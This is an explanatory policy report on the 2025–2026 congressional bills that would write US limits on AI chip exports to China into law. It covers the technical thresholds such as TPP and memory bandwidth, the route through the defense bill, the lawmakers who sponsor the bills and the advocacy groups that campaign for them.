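# Coalitions for and against writing AI chip export limits into law

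## What are the bills, and what would they change?

Export controls are government rules on which goods companies may sell abroad, to whom and on what conditions. U.S. controls cover the most powerful AI chips, the processors (mostly designed by Nvidia) that companies use to train and run AI systems in data centers. The chip rules apply mainly to China. So far the executive branch has set them by regulation, and it can loosen them the same way. Since 2025, members of both parties in Congress have tried to write limits into law, so that only another act of Congress could remove them.

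Most of that effort is concentrated in six bills, three of which are close to passage. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. Congressional leaders had not released the final text as of December 4.

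### How limits work without a statute

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated most of the work of controlling exports to the president, currently through the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled goods and describes each by its technical parameters. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090. To ship one to China, a company applies for an export license, which BIS grants or denies case by case.

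BIS can loosen these controls by rewriting the parameters so that a chip no longer needs a license, or by changing how it judges license applications. An application will normally fail under a "presumption of denial" but has a real chance under "case-by-case review". In January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China. Under the new rule, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026), exporters must certify, among other things, that their Chinese customers screen their own users, and shipments of each chip may not exceed half of its US sales. Even with that cap, by Khawam's account, China could buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, roughly twice what its own factories would probably make in 2026.

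Congress did not vote on any of this. In April 2025, the administration announced that it would bar exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and it reversed that decision a few months later, also without a vote in Congress.

The same power can tighten controls. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department moved in November 2026 to close a loophole in the chip rules. It used an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before it has dealt with public comments. Stricter limits can therefore come without a statute, and sooner. A statute would be more durable, because a later rule can undo an earlier rule but not an act of Congress.

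### How the rules measure a chip

US rules measure a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (how many binary digits the numbers have that it works on):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The multiplication makes scores comparable across number formats, so a chip that does twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers gets the same score in both formats.

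Take the H200. Nvidia's published specifications work out at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, once one sets aside a shortcut for skipping zeros that doubles the advertised figure. Multiplied by 8, that gives a TPP of 15,832. The GAIN AI Act drew its line for the most powerful chips at 4,800, and both the SAFE Chips Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act use the same number. The same sum for three Nvidia chips, with the B200 standing for the Blackwell generation, gives:

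| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Against the 4,800 line |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | About half |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 times |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 7.5 times |

The H20's low score is deliberate. The rules also cover smaller chips with high performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip needs a license if its TPP is at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2. The H20 meets neither test, because its TPP is 32 points below 2,400 and its density is about 2.9.

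Running a finished model often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it does arithmetic, and the H20 has a high memory bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second. The newer bills therefore add bandwidth tests, but they treat the H20 differently. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) covers any data-center chip with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more, which includes the H20. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025), otherwise the stricter bill, sets one threshold at 4,100 for memory and another at 5,000 for memory and chip-to-chip connections combined. The H20 falls just below both, with a combined figure of about 4,900. The drafters appear to have chosen these thresholds to leave the H20 on sale.

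### What each bill would do

The position as of December 4, 2026:

| Bill | Lead sponsors and date | Main effect | Last action | Fixes a chip limit in law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Sen. Jim Banks (R-Ind.); September 2025 | US buyers come before buyers in countries of concern | Passed the Senate within its defense bill, October 2025; left out of the final bill, December 2025 | Yes, but one that depends on US demand |
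| SAFE Chips Act | Sens. Pete Ricketts (R-Neb.) and Chris Coons (D-Del.), with four others; December 2025 | Commerce denies every license above set thresholds; no change to the thresholds for 30 months | Introduced and referred to committee | Yes |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Rep. Brian Mast (R-Fla.), December 2025; Sens. Banks and Elizabeth Warren (D-Mass.), with four others, April 2026 | Ban on Blackwell-class chips; notice to Congress before licenses for lesser ones | Scott agrees to its place in the fiscal 2027 NDAA, December 3, 2026 | Yes |
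| Chip Security Act | Sen. Tom Cotton (R-Ark.) and Rep. Bill Huizenga (R-Mich.); May 2025 | Checks on where exported chips are | Same agreement, December 3, 2026 | No |
| Remote Access Security Act | Rep. Mike Lawler (R-N.Y.); April 2025 | BIS gains power over the use of chips from abroad | Passed the House, January 2026 | No |
| MATCH Act | Rep. Michael Baumgartner (R-Wash.); 2026 | Limits on chipmaking equipment, in step with allies | Same agreement, December 3, 2026 | No; it limits equipment |

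The GAIN AI Act would have required sellers to fill outstanding US orders before exporting advanced chips to China or other adversaries, and barred them from offering foreign buyers a better price, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). While American companies want more chips than Nvidia can supply, this would come close to a ban on sales to China, but in a glut it would restrict very little. The bill also included language on denying licenses for the highest-end processors, as Cointelegraph's *US Senate passes GAIN Act, prioritizing domestic AI and HPC chip sales* noted.

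The SAFE Chips Act is the simplest of the six. Commerce would have to require a license for any data-center chip above the thresholds going to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or a company headquartered in one of them, and deny every application. The bill sets no end date for the denials, though summaries often describe them as lasting 30 months. That figure is how long Commerce must wait before it may change the technical definition, which would then require a majority vote of an interagency committee and a briefing to Congress.

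The AI OVERWATCH Act (Banks has also called it "SI Overwatch") sorts chips into two classes. "Covered" chips, such as the H200, have a total processing performance (TPP) above 4,800 or exceed one of the density or bandwidth thresholds. Commerce could license them only after certifying to Congress that the sale would not help a hostile military, reduce the supply of chips for American buyers or erode the US lead in installed computing power. "Restricted" chips, including Blackwell chips, have a TPP of 21,000 or more, and Commerce would have to refuse every license for them.

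A further clause, meant to prevent another chip like the H20, classifies as restricted any data-center chip that first went on the market after January 1, 2026, and has a TPP of 4,800 or more. A new chip with a TPP of 5,000 could therefore never get a license, even though the older H200, which is three times as powerful, could.

The April text would also have had two immediate effects. It would have canceled every existing license for covered chips in countries of concern, and frozen new ones until two weeks after Commerce sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The text set no deadline for the strategy, so the length of the freeze would have depended on how soon the administration wrote it. The summary of the July version by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), lists the strategy among the key provisions, but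 not the cancellation or the freeze.

The bill would also loosen some controls. American companies that meet security and ownership standards could move covered chips to their own data centers in most other countries without the license that current rules require. The June version, Mast's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would bar such a company from placing most of its computing power outside the United States and would limit owners based in countries of concern to a tenth of the company.

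None of the other three bills limits which chips a company may sell to China. The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. The text that Huizenga offered in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give Commerce a year to require that exported AI chips carry, or come with, a reliable way to check whether anyone has diverted them. On-site audits, regular attestations by a trusted operator, and location checks by "ping" would all qualify. In a ping check, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts an upper bound on the chip's distance from the server.

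Huizenga's text gives Commerce no mandate for kill switches, changes to a chip's physical hardware or checks on chips inside the United States. Commerce could waive the requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress, if it found that they put too heavy a burden on American competitiveness and made certain other findings. It could also recommend easier export rules for chips that carry the checks.

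The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control the use of chips over the internet. The 2018 law controls the movement of goods, so it does not cover a Chinese company that remotely rents Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. The bill would leave BIS to decide when and how to apply the new controls, which would expand the executive branch's discretion. It is not among the three bills in the December agreement, but part of its purpose survives in the AI OVERWATCH Act. Faisal reports that this act now includes language on remote access to chips in overseas data centers, with the backing of Sen. Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican.

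The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and the servicing of that equipment there. Chinese chipmakers need tools from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, which face looser American rules than American toolmakers do. The bill would give partner governments 150 days to align their own controls. An earlier version barred ASML from servicing restricted tools in China, but negotiators softened it to let ASML do so with US permission. The bill would support the chip bills, because a ban on selling chips to China achieves less the more chips China can make itself.

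### Eighteen months and thirty days

The AI OVERWATCH Act's 18-month provision is a ban on sales, though some accounts describe it as a period of review. Senator Jim Banks's office wrote on July 14, 2026, that the Senate's version affirms the existing policy of prohibiting exports of the most advanced chips to countries of concern and "extends it for 18 months". The next day *Tech* (2026), a news report that his office reposted, described the provision as a ban on selling chips like Nvidia's Blackwells, shorter than the two years in an earlier draft. Faisal also describes the December agreement as including a ban of "at least 18 months".

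The confusion probably comes from the bill's history. According to *AI OVERWATCH Act*, from the bill tracker PolicyRisk, the version Mast introduced in December 2025 also contained an 18-month period, but that was how long Commerce had to wait before changing the technical thresholds. The Senate text of April 2026 made that wait 24 months, counted from the delivery of the strategy document, and gave the ban itself no end date. The "two years" in the July news report seems to be this 24-month wait.

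If so, the NDAA version is a bigger concession than a six-month cut. Khawam pointed out that the longer lock would last for most of Trump's second term. If the NDAA were signed in December 2026, its 18-month lock would expire in June 2028, about seven months before that term ends. The decision on Blackwell could then return to the executive branch unless Congress acted again.

A separate provision would require congressional review of sales of the covered chips that Commerce may still license, such as the H200. At least 30 days before approving a sale, Commerce would have to send the application, the proposed license and its certifications to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees. The period would be 60 days for documents that arrive between July 10 and September 7, around the summer recess.

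The drafts differ on what Congress can do in that time. Mast's text forbids the license if Congress enacts a joint resolution against it within the 30 days. The U.S. Senate's April text required the notice and the wait but did not provide for such a resolution. According to Faisal, the December agreement again gives Congress 30 days to block a license.

Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to block a sale that the president wants, because the president can veto a joint resolution. Mast modeled the procedure on the one for arms sales, which dates from 1976. By Khawam's count, members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval under that procedure, and none has stopped a sale. Khawam still sees value in it because it brings decisions into public view and makes the administration use political capital on each controversial license. The certifications may be a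 stronger check. An official would have to state in writing, with the underlying analysis, that a sale of H200s to China leaves American buyers no worse supplied, which would be hard to do while chips are scarce.

### How a measure joins the defense bill

A standalone export-control bill goes first to the committees with jurisdiction, House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking. If they approve it, both chambers must find floor time for it and agree on a single text, and the president must sign it. House Foreign Affairs approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. Even after a bill clears committee in one chamber, the committee chair in the other chamber or the leadership of either chamber can stop it by never scheduling a vote.

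Sponsors can avoid the wait for floor time by adding their bill to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, and the Senate Armed Services Committee calls the fiscal 2027 bill the 66th. Members rarely vote against the whole defense bill because they dislike one provision, and a president who dislikes a provision would have to veto everything else too. Lawmakers therefore also use the NDAA for subjects with little connection to the military. LawAI, a legal research group, calls it one of Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy.

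The Armed Services Committee in each chamber writes its own version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), usually by early summer. House members then submit amendments to the Rules Committee, which decides which ones the chamber may vote on. Mast and Huizenga submitted their texts to that committee in June 2026. In the Senate, the more common route is the manager's amendment, a package of agreed additions that the Armed Services chair offers as a single amendment. Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025) reported that the chair, Roger Wicker of Mississippi, proposed the US-buyers-first rule in his own amendment in September 2025. The manager's amendment of July 2026 included all three of the bills now in the agreement.

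After that, leaders of the two chambers negotiate one final text, and most of the selection among provisions happens at this stage. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House had passed its version by October 15, 2026, but the Senate's had passed only in committee. The negotiators therefore did not need a full Senate vote to begin. For a provision outside military policy, they normally seek the consent of the committees with jurisdiction over it, which is why the export-control bills needed Scott, who has no formal role in writing the defense bill.

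Committee chairs also use this stage to advance their own bills. Scott's committee got several measures into the final text of December 2025, including limits on American investment in China (Senate Banking Committee, *Chairman Scott Celebrates Key Banking Committee National Security Wins*, 2025).

Once the leaders publish the final text, the two chambers normally vote on it without amending it. The fiscal 2026 text ran to more than 3,000 pages, according to MeriTalk, and came out on a Sunday night in early December. The Senate passed it 77 to 20 within two weeks, and Trump signed it the next day. Members who wanted to restore the GAIN AI Act, which the Senate had approved in October, had no realistic chance to do so in that time.

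## Who in Congress wants the limits in law?

Support for the bills comes from both parties, mainly from members who already oversee export controls, intelligence or foreign policy. In the Senate, Republicans and Democrats have usually sponsored the bills together. The House effort began with Republican committee chairs, and Democrats joined later. These were the main supporters as of December 4, 2026:

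| Member | Role | Part in the bills |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Jim Banks (R-Ind.) | Banking Committee | Leads GAIN AI and AI OVERWATCH |
| Sen. Tom Cotton (R-Ark.) | Chairs Intelligence | Leads Chip Security; cosponsors SAFE Chips |
| Sen. Pete Ricketts (R-Neb.) | Chairs the Foreign Relations subcommittee on East Asia | Leads SAFE Chips and the Senate's MATCH Act |
| Sen. Dave McCormick (R-Pa.) | Banking Committee | Cosponsors SAFE Chips; backs the remote-access language in AI OVERWATCH |
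| Sen. Elizabeth Warren (D-Mass.) | Top Democrat on Banking | Leads AI OVERWATCH with Banks |
| Sen. Chuck Schumer (D-N.Y.) | Minority leader | Cosponsors the MATCH Act |
| Sen. Chris Coons (D-Del.) | Top Democrat on the East Asia subcommittee | Leads SAFE Chips with Ricketts |
| Sen. Andy Kim (D-N.J.) | Banking Committee | Cosponsors SAFE Chips and the MATCH Act |
| Sen. Jeanne Shaheen (D-N.H.) | Top Democrat on Foreign Relations | Cosponsors SAFE Chips |
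| Rep. Brian Mast (R-Fla.) | Chairs Foreign Affairs | Leads AI OVERWATCH |
| Rep. Bill Huizenga (R-Mich.) | Chairs the Foreign Affairs subcommittee that oversees export controls | Leads Chip Security; cosponsors AI OVERWATCH |
| Rep. John Moolenaar (R-Mich.) | Chairs the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | Cosponsors AI OVERWATCH |
| Rep. Rick Crawford (R-Ark.) | Chairs Intelligence | Cosponsors AI OVERWATCH |

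Banks, Ricketts, McCormick, Warren and Kim all sit on the Senate Banking Committee. Its chair, Tim Scott, decided whether to let their bills into the NDAA.

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House with six Republican cosponsors, all committee or subcommittee chairs, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025). By the time Ripon Advance reported the committee's January 2026 vote in *House Foreign Affairs Committee passes Mast’s AI OVERWATCH Act*, more than a dozen other members from both parties had signed on.

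### A committee that cannot pass bills

Much of the House's evidence about Nvidia comes from Moolenaar's Select Committee, which can investigate, hold hearings, publish reports and send recommendations or draft legislation to the standing committees. It cannot send a bill to the floor, because *H. Res. 11* (2023), the House resolution that created it, gives it "no authority to take legislative action on any bill or resolution".

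The House Select Committee on China has investigative powers close to those of a standing committee. Its *Rules of the Select Committee* let the chair issue a subpoena alone but require a majority vote of the members for a formal report. Letters need no vote, and Moolenaar has made several of his main arguments about chips in letters to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick can ignore their advice, but the letters disclose company records that would otherwise stay private.

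To change the law, Moolenaar needs allies with jurisdiction, above all Mast. The two chairs and Crawford have also investigated together, and in November 2026 they wrote to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to request an interview. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* that Moolenaar was ready to subpoena Huang if the two sides could not agree on a date.

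The committee's top Democrat is Ro Khanna of California, whose district lies in Silicon Valley. He took over after Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois stepped down in January 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026).

### What the committee found

The committee's best-known findings concern DeepSeek, the Chinese AI lab whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in early 2025. In a report that April, the committee accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China through infrastructure tied to a Chinese military company, censoring its answers to suit the Communist Party, and stealing intellectual property from American AI firms.

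Moolenaar repeated those charges in a January 2026 letter to Lutnick from the House Select Committee on China (2026), and added one about Nvidia. According to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026), the letter quoted Nvidia as attributing R1's performance to "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware". The hardware was the H800, which Nvidia had made for China to comply with the 2022 US rules and which BIS barred in 2023. Nvidia had also proposed offering DeepSeek's model to businesses as a product that would run on Nvidia chips. The committee said when it released the letter that the Chinese military later adopted DeepSeek's technology.

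Moolenaar did not claim that Nvidia knew of any military use. He wrote that nothing in the public record at the time marked DeepSeek as a military contractor, and that Nvidia treated it as "a legitimate commercial partner deserving of standard technical support". This strengthens the case for limiting which chips can be sold rather than who can buy them. If Nvidia could work that closely with DeepSeek without seeing a military connection, a license that depends on screening the buyer offers little protection. DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download, so the Chinese military could use them without buying a chip from Nvidia.

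In December 2025, after Trump decided to allow H200 sales, Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick that China remained far behind the United States in total computing power. He also argued that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, was weaker than it looked. The House Select Committee on China quoted the letter as saying that evidence suggested Huawei's flagship chip "was not made in China, but in Taiwan and South Korea". Moolenaar was answering people who thought H200 sales would do little harm because China could soon make something comparable.

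Sponsors have made the same points, although their statements introducing the bills did not cite the committee's reports. Ricketts's office wrote that China cannot make AI chips in the quality and quantity it needs and relies on smuggling or legal imports from the United States. Mast's bill required the administration to assess China's own chip production before approving any exports. The letter about Nvidia and DeepSeek came a week after the House Foreign Affairs vote, but it was available to Banks and Warren when they introduced the Senate version in April.

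The sponsors did not take up Moolenaar's most original proposal. In the summer of 2025, he urged Commerce to adopt a "rolling technical threshold" (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*). Under it, Nvidia could sell China chips slightly better than the best that Chinese firms could mass-produce, and the limit would rise as those firms improved. A separate cap would hold China's total AI computing power to 10 percent of the American total.

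The two parts of this plan could conflict, because as Chinese factories improved, American companies could sell better chips but might have to sell fewer of them. For example, if the United States had computing power equal to 10 million H200s, China could have the equivalent of 1 million. If Chinese factories had supplied 800,000 of those, American companies could sell China only the remaining 200,000. The main bills instead set fixed numerical limits, which are easier to write into law and enforce but become stricter in practice as chips everywhere get faster.

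The House Select Committee on China has since turned to Chinese software as well. Its joint report of November 2026, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, concerns American companies' use of Chinese models, which none of the three bills in the December agreement would restrict.

### Military risk and the lead in computing power

House Republicans talk mostly about the military. Mast told the Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026 that the bill would keep chips "out of the hands of Chinese commie spies" and that Nvidia wanted to sell millions of them to "Chinese military companies like Alibaba and Tencent". The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies covers those it considers tied to the Chinese military, and can include companies that sell mainly to ordinary consumers. Darin LaHood of Illinois, who chairs the Intelligence subcommittee on the National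 Security Agency and cyber matters, spoke of the chips' role in biodefense, intelligence and weapon systems.

Nvidia has replied that the Chinese military has not bought its chips. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* cites a New York Times report that the military has been "openly seeking" them since 2019. Both could be true, since the military may have sought the chips without buying any.

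Talking Points Memo also cites a clearer example of military use, though it offers weaker support for these bills. In August 2026 Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin module inside a Russian cruise missile. The Jetson is a small computer for robots and drones, far below the bills' thresholds, and US law already bars exports to Russia for military use. Nvidia said that it had not sold the product line in Russia but that the products were available on resale markets. A ban on Blackwell chips would not have stopped that module, though better enforcement might have.

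In the Senate, the sponsors of the SAFE Chips Act put more weight on the overall lead in computing power. Ricketts credits the American lead in AI largely to its dominance in computing power. "Denying Beijing access to these AI chips is essential to our national security," he said in *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2025). Coons said that "we cannot give them the technological keys to our future", and Shaheen called sales of advanced chips to Beijing "tantamount to surrendering a vital U.S. advantage".

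On this view, it hardly matters who the Chinese buyer is, because even a chip that runs a shopping assistant adds to China's total and frees another chip for other work. Someone who holds this view should want a flat ban, or at least a cap on quantity. If the worry is only about military use, a license with conditions might be enough, provided the government can find out where the chips end up and how they are used. The two leading bills roughly follow this division. The SAFE Chips Act would impose a flat ban, while Mast's original bill would require safeguards and review.

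Crawford is one supporter who doesn't fit the pattern. He said the United States must "starve China of the compute they need to compete", which is an argument for a flat ban, but the bill he was supporting would still let Commerce license some sales.

### Who should bargain with Beijing

Neither argument is a reason to put the limits in a statute, since BIS could impose the same ones by regulation. Supporters of a statute also have to argue that the executive branch cannot be relied on to keep the limits, and the parties describe that problem very differently.

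Democrats blame Trump for weakening export controls. At a news conference in September 2026, with Chinese leader Xi Jinping about to visit the White House, Schumer called Trump "the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls". Warren said that Congress should set the policy by law and that "tech billionaires like Nvidia's Jensen Huang" should not negotiate it away for their own profit. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported both remarks and the reply from White House spokesman Kush Desai, who said that the same Democrats had stood by while the Biden administration let critical technology flow abroad, and that Trump had put in place "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history".

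In July 2026 Warren also used a statutory power to demand information on how the administration had enforced the chip controls, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). She did not need the Republican majority to make the demand.

Republican sponsors usually present the bills as a way to make Trump's own policy permanent. Cotton said the SAFE Chips Act "will codify current administration policy". Moolenaar gave a more general reason in a November 2026 television interview, saying that Congress had to act "for certainty for the private sector and for continuity between administrations" (House Select Committee on China, *ICYMI*, 2026).

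Ricketts and Coons introduced the SAFE Chips Act on December 4, 2025, when U.S. policy still kept the H200 out of China. Republicans had presented the bill as support for the president's policy. On December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China, so the same bill would now have overruled him.

Members reacted to the H200 decision in very different tones. Moolenaar (2025) wrote to Lutnick of "serious concerns" about giving China "potentially millions of chips", but also said he was "fully committed to advancing President Trump's vision" for American dominance in AI. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Amo (2026), a Rhode Island Democrat, House members expressed "alarm and opposition" to the decision and named Trump in the first sentence.

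Members of Congress have found it easier to agree on criticizing Nvidia, because a Republican can attack the company, or even the Commerce Department, without attacking the president. After Huang testified to Scott's committee on December 3, 2026, Banks accused him of knowing that chips were reaching China and said he "wants to sell more", according to PBS News' *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026). Moolenaar has also asked how far Huang influenced the department's opposition to export controls.

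### The comparison with arms sales

Mast bases his case for a statute on the powers of Congress. When he introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, he said it would let Congress oversee chip sales to adversaries "just as it does with arms sales". The bill is modeled on the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, and the Foreign Affairs Committee argues that any technology able to shift military power should get the same treatment.

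The comparison helps Mast politically because it makes the bill look like an ordinary extension of an old power, and he can make it without accusing Trump of anything. It also suits his committee, which already handles arms sales in the House.

The comparison with arms sales works less well as a description of what the bill would do. Resolutions of disapproval have never stopped an arms sale, so Congress mostly exerts its influence earlier. By custom, the State Department shows a planned sale to the leaders of the House and Senate foreign affairs committees before it gives formal notice, and any of them can delay the sale by placing a hold on it. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require formal notice for chips but not this earlier review, though future administrations might adopt it voluntarily.

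Another difference is that the arms-sales procedure mainly covers sales to allies and partners. The United States has refused to sell arms to China since 1989, so if advanced chips are like weapons, the precedent for China is a ban, and review by Congress would be more lenient.

### How firm is the alliance?

The supporters disagree most about the H200, which the SAFE Chips Act would keep out of China and the AI OVERWATCH Act would leave to review. Moolenaar has publicly distinguished older chips from the newest ones. In November he said "the key question is what type of chips" and called Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, the "crown jewels". Keith Self of Texas, another cosponsor of the AI OVERWATCH Act, had said that advanced chips in general "should and will stay in the United States".

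The members who want the limits in law disagree even about the H20. Moolenaar opposed the 2025 decision to resume H20 sales, but the SAFE Chips Act would allow those sales to continue.

The December agreement settled the main difference by leaving the H200 subject to review. Faisal reported that Warren, who backs all three bills in the agreement, began her summary of them with "Don't send chips to China", although the agreement would still allow some chips to go there. Supporters of a flat ban could accept this, perhaps partly because little was at stake for the moment. H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and Nvidia has since stopped selling the chips it had licenses for. If Chinese demand returned, the disagreement would matter again.

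It is harder to tell how many Republicans would vote for the limits over Trump's objection. Two members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted against the AI OVERWATCH Act in January, and none voted against the committee's version of the Chip Security Act in March. But as of mid-July the administration had not publicly taken a position on the bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report reposted by Senator Jim Banks' office. The plan to put the bills in the NDAA would also spare members a separate vote on chips, so a Republican senator could support the whole defense bill without choosing between the president and the China hawks.

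Scott was the most important Republican to withhold support. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, reports that he first signaled support for the bills on December 3, 2026. That was more than four months after the Senate's manager's amendment included them. The delay could reflect deference to Trump or a chair's usual wish to control bills in his own area.

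In November, John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader, backed an investigation of Huang's influence on chip policy but said it would be "wrong" to make assumptions about how close Huang and Trump had been.

Kevin Cramer of North Dakota, a Republican on the Banking Committee, told Politico in November that even if Trump's opposition reduced other Republicans' interest, Warren and several Republicans on the committee would "put the screws to these people". Talking Points Memo, which quoted the remark, wrote that a veto-proof majority for tighter controls was possible, but neither chamber has tested that with a recorded vote on the AI OVERWATCH Act alone.

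Democrats, too, have put other priorities ahead of the chip limits. In July they voted against opening debate on the Senate's defense bill because of its cost and their opposition to the war with Iran, even though its manager's amendment contained all three chip measures. Two months later, the bill was stuck until after the elections, and Schumer and Warren were pressing Republicans for votes on the same measures.

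The roles in the table will change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. Warren, a lead sponsor, is in line to chair the Banking Committee, and the bills needed the consent of that committee's chair this year. Mast and Moolenaar will lose their chairmanships. The Select Committee will end with the current Congress unless the new House renews it.

If the House renews the select committee, Khanna would be an obvious candidate to lead it, and his priorities differ from Moolenaar's. He planned a virtual hearing for September 23, 2026, to call for an agreement between the United States and China to pace the development of AI and reduce the risk of losing control of it (House Select Committee on China Democrats, 2026). That same day, Schumer and Warren were demanding that Trump keep export controls out of the talks with Xi. A Democrat can want both the agreement and the controls,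 but access to chips is one of the few things the United States could offer China in return for such an agreement, and a statutory ban would prevent it from offering the most powerful ones while the ban lasted.

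## Which outside groups campaign on the bills?

Six advocacy groups with quite different interests support the lawmakers who want the limits written into law. FDD Action is the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a conservative think tank that works on foreign threats. Heritage Action is the lobbying arm of the Heritage Foundation, another conservative think tank. American Compass, led by Oren Cass, wants Republicans to give up free trade and protect American industry. The Foundation for American Innovation is a right-leaning technology think tank. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Alliance for Secure AI work on the risks of AI.

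American Compass goes furthest, calling for a complete ban on sales of advanced AI chips to China. FDD Action would allow some sales after Congress reviewed them. ARI first campaigned for the GAIN AI Act, which would have allowed sales to China once American buyers had their chips. It later endorsed all three bills in the December agreement.

### Three letters to Congress

On September 9, 2025, ARI's president, Brad Carson, and Cass sent the Senate a letter asking it to keep the GAIN AI Act in that year's defense bill. They argued that chips for China use the same memory, substrates and packaging lines as the chips Americans want, so each shipment lengthens the wait at home (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025). Nvidia had denied that there was a shortage, but Carson and Cass quoted Huang, who had told investors two weeks earlier, "Everything's sold out." They added that if chips were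 plentiful, Nvidia could fill every American order and then sell to China, so the bill would cost it nothing.

That is a good reply to Nvidia, but the bill would have burdened exporters somewhat even when chips were plentiful. They would still have had to certify that each shipment caused no backlog, and a company that can't predict next quarter's American orders can't promise much to a Chinese customer.

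By June 17, 2026, the demands had grown to five. In FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), 22 people asked the leaders of both parties in both chambers to add these measures to the defense bill:

- the AI OVERWATCH Act
- the Chip Security Act
- the MATCH Act
- limits on China's remote access to American computing power, with identity checks on customers by cloud firms
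- sanctions for "distillation attacks", in which a developer puts huge numbers of queries to an American model and uses the answers to copy its abilities

The December agreement includes the first three and, by Faisal's account, some language on the fourth.

The signatories gave their affiliations for identification only. Five worked for FDD or FDD Action and three for the Hudson Institute, another hawkish think tank. The others included Eric Gastfriend of ARI, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, Autumn Dorsey of Heritage, two people from the Foundation for American Innovation, and Jon Toomey of the Coalition for a Prosperous America, which lobbies for domestic producers.

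They endorsed the AI OVERWATCH Act, but one principle in their letter is stricter than the bill. They wrote that Washington should not sell China high-end chips that Chinese companies cannot make themselves. That would rule out the H200, since the Institute for Progress, a think tank, expects no comparable Chinese chip before late 2027. The bill would still let the government license H200 sales.

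The signatories also wanted Congress to require location checks on advanced chips and reports of suspected smuggling. Companies that track shipments, verify locations or audit data centers have a commercial reason to back the Chip Security Act, because it would make an optional service a condition of exporting. How much they would earn depends on what Commerce accepts. Huizenga's text allows audits and attestations as well as ping checks, so there could be plenty of work for outside firms, but they would get little if chipmakers met the rule with their own software.

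The third letter, dated August 27, 2026, went only to two Republicans, Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise. Chris Griswold of American Compass, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation and Steve Chartan of Heritage Action asked them to keep the three bills in the final defense text. No AI safety group signed. The letter, published in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026), quotes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan on the need to deny adversaries advanced computing power. The quotation let the groups cite the administration's own policy in support of bills that the White House and the technology industry opposed, as Chalfant (2026) reported that day in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*.

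The three also cited reports that a Chinese developer had trained its Kimi K3 model on restricted Blackwell chips, at least partly inside China. This is a better argument for the Chip Security Act than for a statutory ban, since the chips reached China even though the rules already barred them.

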